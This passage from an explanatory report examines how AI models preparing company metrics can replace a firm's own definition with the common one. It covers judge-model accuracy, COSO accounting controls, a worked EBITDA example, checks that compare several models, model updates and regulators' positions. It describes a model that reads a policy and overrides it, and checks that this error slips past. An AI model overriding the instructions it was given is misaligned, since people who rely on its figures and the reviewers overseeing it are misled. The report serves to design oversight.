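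On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judge's agreement with human reviewers was 0.04 on 234 queries drawn mainly from those it had flagged, and 0.42 on a random sample of 200. Hiding the query results, which contained the unfamiliar grades, raised the first score to 0.37, but the judge then missed 60% of the faulty queries. Two newer models, Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Opus 4.7, scored about 0.7 on the first set and above 0.9 on the random sample.

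Combining judges helps only if each is good. Adding GPT-4o-mini to a stronger judge lowered agreement with people. When three stronger judges had to be unanimous, they decided 90% of the hard cases with an agreement of 0.79 and left the rest to human reviewers. But unanimity is less reassuring when checking for a substituted definition, because models that learned the same common definition could all reject the same correct query.

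A judge also has to notice small faults in columns and filters, where local definitions often differ from common ones. On *NL2SQL-BUGs* (2025), a set of 999 faulty and 1,019 correct queries, the models tested, which are now old, identified a wrong column in only 19–33% of cases and a wrong filter value in 34–49%. Luo and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, also an old model, was no better than chance at spotting misused metrics from a research paper alone (49.0% accuracy), but reached 73.5% when it could also read the code and logs. Even then, it missed 24% of the misuses and raised false alarms on 29% of the sound projects.

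Giving the judge the definition does not always solve the problem. In their pilot, Zhu and colleagues gave two small open models the definition along with each query. The models rejected almost all of the 104 wrong queries, but they also rejected most of the 33 correct ones (29 for one model and 32 for the other). Adding a checklist and the results on current data cut one model's false alarms to one, but it then caught only 68 of the wrong queries. Running the queries on eight chosen ledgers caught 101 of the wrong queries and raised no false alarms. Each rejection also came with a ledger on which the query and the definition gave different numbers, so a reviewer could confirm the error without relying on another model's judgment.

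## Whether accounting controls work on AI systems

A company that reports its metrics every quarter needs a routine that catches a substituted definition every time, not only when someone runs a special test. On the fourth view, accountants already have one. They write and date policies, reconcile figures, restate earlier periods after a change, recalculate results and have a responsible person sign off on them. But accountants designed these controls for figures prepared by people, and some work less well when a model prepares the figure.

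COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) gives detailed advice on adapting accounting controls to AI systems. COSO, which is sponsored by five US accounting and finance associations, publishes a widely used framework for internal control, the checks that keep a company's operations and reports reliable. Its advice on AI is not binding. The advice covers "transformation rules", which turn raw data into usable data, and the definition of adjusted EBITDA fits that description.

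### A change of definition in mid-year

A hypothetical company adds stock compensation back until June 30 and counts it as a cost from July 1. A model prepares the figures.

| | January–March | April–June | July–September | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating profit | 10 | 11 | 12 | 33 |
| Depreciation and amortization | +4 | +4 | +4 | +12 |
| Restructuring | +1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Adjusted EBITDA, new definition | 15 | 15 | 17 | 47 |
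| Stock compensation | +2 | +2 | +3 | +7 |
| Adjusted EBITDA, old definition | 17 | 17 | 20 | 54 |

The old definition is also the common one, so a model that ignored the policy would still have got every figure right in the first half of the year. Its accurate record for those months is therefore no evidence that it will follow the new policy. For July–September, the correct figure is 17, but a model that uses the common definition reports 20.

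The table below shows which controls catch that error, depending on its cause.

| Control | Model never had the new definition | Model had access but did not find or read it | Model read it and overrode it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy with an owner | Prevents the error if the policy reaches the model | No | No |
| Dated versions and a saved prompt | Yes | Only if the prompt lacked the definition | No |
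| Reconciliation with a line for each rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restated earlier periods | Only when the policy changes | Only when the policy changes | Only when the policy changes |
| Independent recomputation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sign-off without other evidence | No | No | No |

### The policy and its versions

COSO recommends naming an owner for each AI tool and charting who is responsible for the prompts, the documents the model searches and the transformation rules. In the example, the company's controller owns the definition and approves the change in June. The controller then has to update every copy the model can reach, including saved prompts, the accounting manual and old queries. COSO also advises notifying everyone who depends on a rule before a change to it takes effect. These steps help when the model would otherwise lack the new definition, but not when it has the definition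 and fails to use it or substitutes another.

COSO wants companies to keep a version history for prompts and rules, with approvals and a way to restore an earlier version. But an effective date alone can be ambiguous. Suppose the new definition says "effective July 1" and a manager asks the model to compare the third quarter with the second. The model may apply the old definition to the second quarter and the new one to the third, and report a profit of 17 for both. Profit then looks flat, although under the new definition it rose from 15 to 17. The model's reading of the policy is reasonable, so the policy needs clearer wording, such as "use in all reports issued from July 1, including comparison figures for earlier quarters".

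If the system saves each prompt with the version of the definition it included, a reviewer can see whether the model was given the old version or none at all when it computed the third-quarter figure. If the model was given the new version but didn't apply it, the record won't show that error.

### Reconciliation and restatement

COSO suggests reconciling data before and after a transformation to find missing records. In one illustration, a carrier changed its data format, and fuel surcharges dropped out of an unnamed company's cost reports. The total kept the same name but no longer included the surcharges, so its definition had changed without anyone deciding to change it. The company responded with a nightly check that every expected field had arrived.

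Such a check would pass the wrong figure of 20, because no data are missing. A line-by-line reconciliation would expose the error, whatever caused it, by showing 3 added for stock compensation, an adjustment the new policy doesn't allow. But a broad line such as "other adjustments" could hide the 3, as a similar line did at DXC. Many operating metrics also have no official figure to start from. For active customers, the company would have to use something else, such as the number of customer accounts.

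Disclosing changes to a metric's definition works as a control on managers because they know when they have made one. When a model substitutes the common definition, nobody has decided to change the metric, so there is no decision to disclose. In an ordinary quarter, this control therefore misses the error, whatever its cause.

This check is more useful in a quarter when the policy changes. Restating the April–June figure under the new definition should lower it from 17 to 15, with the difference being that quarter's stock compensation. If the model's restated figure is still 17, it has used the old definition. The nine-month total also needs checking, because a model that adds the two published figures to a correct third-quarter figure gets 17 + 17 + 17 = 51, which is wrong under both definitions.

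### Recomputation and sign-off

*Considering Recent COSO Guidance*, an article from the accountants' society TSCPA, notes that a generative AI application has no independent way to verify its own output. The check has to come from outside the application. A person or program that recomputes the metric under the new policy gets 17, and the difference of 3 from the model's figure identifies stock compensation as the source of the discrepancy. Recomputing works for all three causes, but only if it uses the right version of the policy. If nobody updated the checking program in July, it will also return 20 and appear to confirm the error.

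COSO accepts recalculating either every item or a sample. A random sample is a weak check for this error, because if one of a company's 200 metrics is wrong, a sample of ten has a 5% chance of including it. Recalculating every metric whose definition is unusual or has recently changed would be better.

COSO distinguishes between reviewers who rely on an AI system when they sign off and those who don't. In its example, software matches accounting entries to supporting documents. A manager relies on the software if they approve the matches using only its output, but not if they repeat some or all of the matching. When managers rely on the output as evidence that a financial reporting control works, COSO expects the company to document the prompt, settings and model version, explain how it chose any samples, and keep the evidence.

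By that standard, a controller who reads the model's explanation and approves 20 has relied on the model, and the signature adds little. It adds more if the controller has seen the version of the definition, the reconciliation and the recomputed figure. DXC's assistant controller lacked this kind of evidence.

### Where models differ from managers

The main objection to treating a model as one more preparer is that its errors may not come from a motive to make the business look better, so a reviewer who looks only for flattering changes can miss them. For example, the common definition would make the invented retailer with 1,360 active customers look 26% smaller.

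Recomputation answers this objection because it compares two numbers and works the same way whichever is higher. The company has to investigate differences in both directions, and it needs to change any review that checks only favorable results.

People can still have a motive to skew the figures when a model prepares them, because whoever writes the definition in the prompt may have a bonus that depends on the result. Adding "excludes unusual staff costs" to a prompt is quicker than persuading an accounting team to reclassify those costs. COSO therefore recommends that people who can change an AI system's settings not approve its output. A company needs this separation as well as the checks for substitution.

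An analyst's old habit affects the reports that analyst prepares, but a model that many departments use can repeat the same error in all their reports. This consistency also makes a model easier to test. Before every reporting date, a company can test it on hundreds of cases where the common definition and the company's own give different results, which is more testing than an employee could reasonably be asked to do.

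### Whether a second model is an independent check

COSO's list of checks includes comparing the outputs of independent models. This works well if the models make different mistakes. Suppose one model substitutes the common definition in 50 of 1,000 figures. If a second model does so in 5% of cases, independently of the first, it will repeat two or three of the 50 errors, and the comparison will expose the rest. But the two models may have learned the same definition from similar public text. If the second model repeats 40 of the errors, the comparison will expose only ten.

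*Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) measures how closely AI models agree, but not how often they make the same error. Seven models from different developers scored managers' answers to analysts in the same 1,946 earnings calls, held by S&P 500 companies in 2024. The models scored each call on 13 measures, using the same definitions and scales. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.52, where 1 means that they put the calls in the same order and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.

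Agreement between the models was highest for sentiment, at 0.85. However, their average sentiment score had a correlation of only 0.29 with an established measure, which subtracts the number of negative words from the number of positive words and divides by the length of the text. The prompt defined sentiment more broadly and never asked for a word count, so the models had not made a mistake. The result still shows that models can agree closely on one meaning of a term while an established measure uses another. If a company's policy defined sentiment by the word count and the models used the broader meaning, comparing their scores with one another would not reveal the error.

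Agreement was lowest, with a correlation of 0.23, on the measure with the most explicit rule. The models had to count specific items, such as names, dates and sums of money, and divide by the total number of words. The median count ranged from 12 for OpenAI's model to 100 for Google's, and some models reported a tenth of the true word count. When the researchers substituted the correct word counts, the correlation rose to 0.47. So a good part of the disagreement came from miscounting words, which ordinary software counts reliably, but the models also differed over which items to count.

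Disagreement between models can also reveal that a definition is too loose. In a Best Buy call from November 2024, managers discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model cited the tariffs and gave the call a political-risk score of 0.75, while Alibaba's model mentioned the same discussion and gave 0.00. A company that sees such a gap should check whether its policy covers the case before deciding which model is wrong.

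A model's confidence helps little in choosing which answers to review. COSO suggests sending output to a person when confidence falls below a tested threshold, but in this study the correlation between models only fell from 0.52 to 0.48 when both were relatively confident. A company that wants such a threshold for its metrics should first check whether the model's reported confidence drops when it substitutes a definition.

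Averaging several models' answers does not replace recomputing the metric. Boustanifar and Mansouri found that the average of all seven models ranked the calls reliably on ten of the 13 measures, but gave reliable score levels on only five. A lender who requires adjusted EBITDA of at least 65 needs a reliable level, so a reliable ranking is not enough. When models disagree, a reviewer has reason to investigate, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that a figure follows the company's definition.

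### When the model changes

Another objection is that a developer can change a company's figures by updating a model, even if the company's policy stays the same. Boustanifar and Mansouri's work suggests how large the effect could be. They rescored 250 of the calls with newer models from OpenAI and Google, released by September 2026, using the same prompts. On the counting task, the correlation between the two developers' models rose from 0.37 to 0.61. Their correlation with a conventional program that applies the counting rule also rose, from 0.52 to 0.57 for OpenAI and from 0.44 to 0.65 for Google.

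The newer models were better at the task, but if a company switched to one between two quarters, part of the change in its figures could come from the switch, and readers would mistake that part for a change in the business.

A company can treat a model update as a change of preparer. A careful company would not rely on a previous accountant's record to let a new one publish figures, and it can apply the same rule to a new model. In one COSO example, a company retrains an expense-monitoring model and tests the new version alongside the old one. The control's owner and the reviewers must both approve the new version before the company uses it. In another, a supplier's update makes a tool worse at reading scanned contracts. The company finds the problem through quarterly monitoring and restores the earlier version within 24 hours.

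For metrics, the company can run its discriminating cases and the previous quarter's figures through both versions and investigate every difference. By the rule of three, 60 independent cases will usually expose a substitution rate of 5% or more, so the test can be short.

This reply works only if the company knows about the update. COSO warns that companies have limited knowledge of when and how suppliers change their models, and suggests requiring suppliers to give notice. If a company can't lock the model version it uses, running the test cases just before each report would be a reasonable precaution.

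### What regulators and professional bodies ask for

Companies already use generative AI to draft parts of their financial reports and gather information for journal entries, according to a newspaper report cited in *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency*, a speech from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees US auditors.

The SEC's staff have so far preferred general principles. In June 2025, an SEC accounting official named risk assessment and the ability to retrace an algorithm's steps as key safeguards, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Cautions Companies on Risks AI Poses to Financial Reporting* (2025). The accounting firm EY (2025) reported that in December the staff stressed human oversight and reminded auditors to understand and document the design of AI models used in internal control.

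Retracing a model's steps would help auditors detect a substituted definition, because a saved query shows which formula the model used. Documenting the model's design would help less. Even with a full description of a commercial model, an auditor would have to test its output to find out which definition of adjusted EBITDA it had learned and whether it would follow a policy that defines the term differently.

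Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, said in June 2026 that AI was changing too fast for prescriptive guidance. According to *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting* (Ho, 2026), Dusza pointed companies to COSO's framework and the SEC's existing guidance on internal control, and said the staff might issue reminders within months. Dusza also asked whether managers know what AI their service providers use. This matters for metric definitions because a company can't give its policy to a model it doesn't know about.

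The PCAOB's position is less settled. CalCPA, a California accountants' society, reports that audit firms mostly believe existing standards allow them to use generative AI, but that the PCAOB has not formally confirmed this. In late 2025, the board's staff issued guidance on judging whether electronic information is reliable. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) describes dozens of letters urging the board to put AI near the top of its agenda.

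Professional bodies have focused on questions for people who oversee the work. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents US audit firms, published a list of questions for boards' audit committees in July 2024. CAQ (2024) cites a survey in which 66% of respondents said their committee had spent too little time on AI governance. In October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, advised auditors to find out early how much a company relies on AI in its reporting. The institute still plans to add detail on how to evaluate audit evidence when a company uses AI, according to Bacudo (2026) in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*.

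COSO's guidance is more specific than the SEC staff's remarks. It recommends writing every transformation rule in plain language, keeping a data dictionary that names the rules' owners, testing every rule automatically and formally approving each change. A company that did this for its metrics and tested them with discriminating cases would have most of what it needs. Some companies may be far from that point. Corporate Board Member's *What Audit Partners Are Seeing On AI* reports that in a spring 2026 survey of audit partners, 33% pointed to a lack of in-house AI expertise and control capability, and 26% to poor documentation of models, assumptions and decision logic.

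Much of this guidance covers financial statements and the controls behind them. US companies normally report the figures most open to substitution outside those statements, so these figures get the least outside scrutiny. A US company that wants these controls on its own metrics will usually have to extend them voluntarily.
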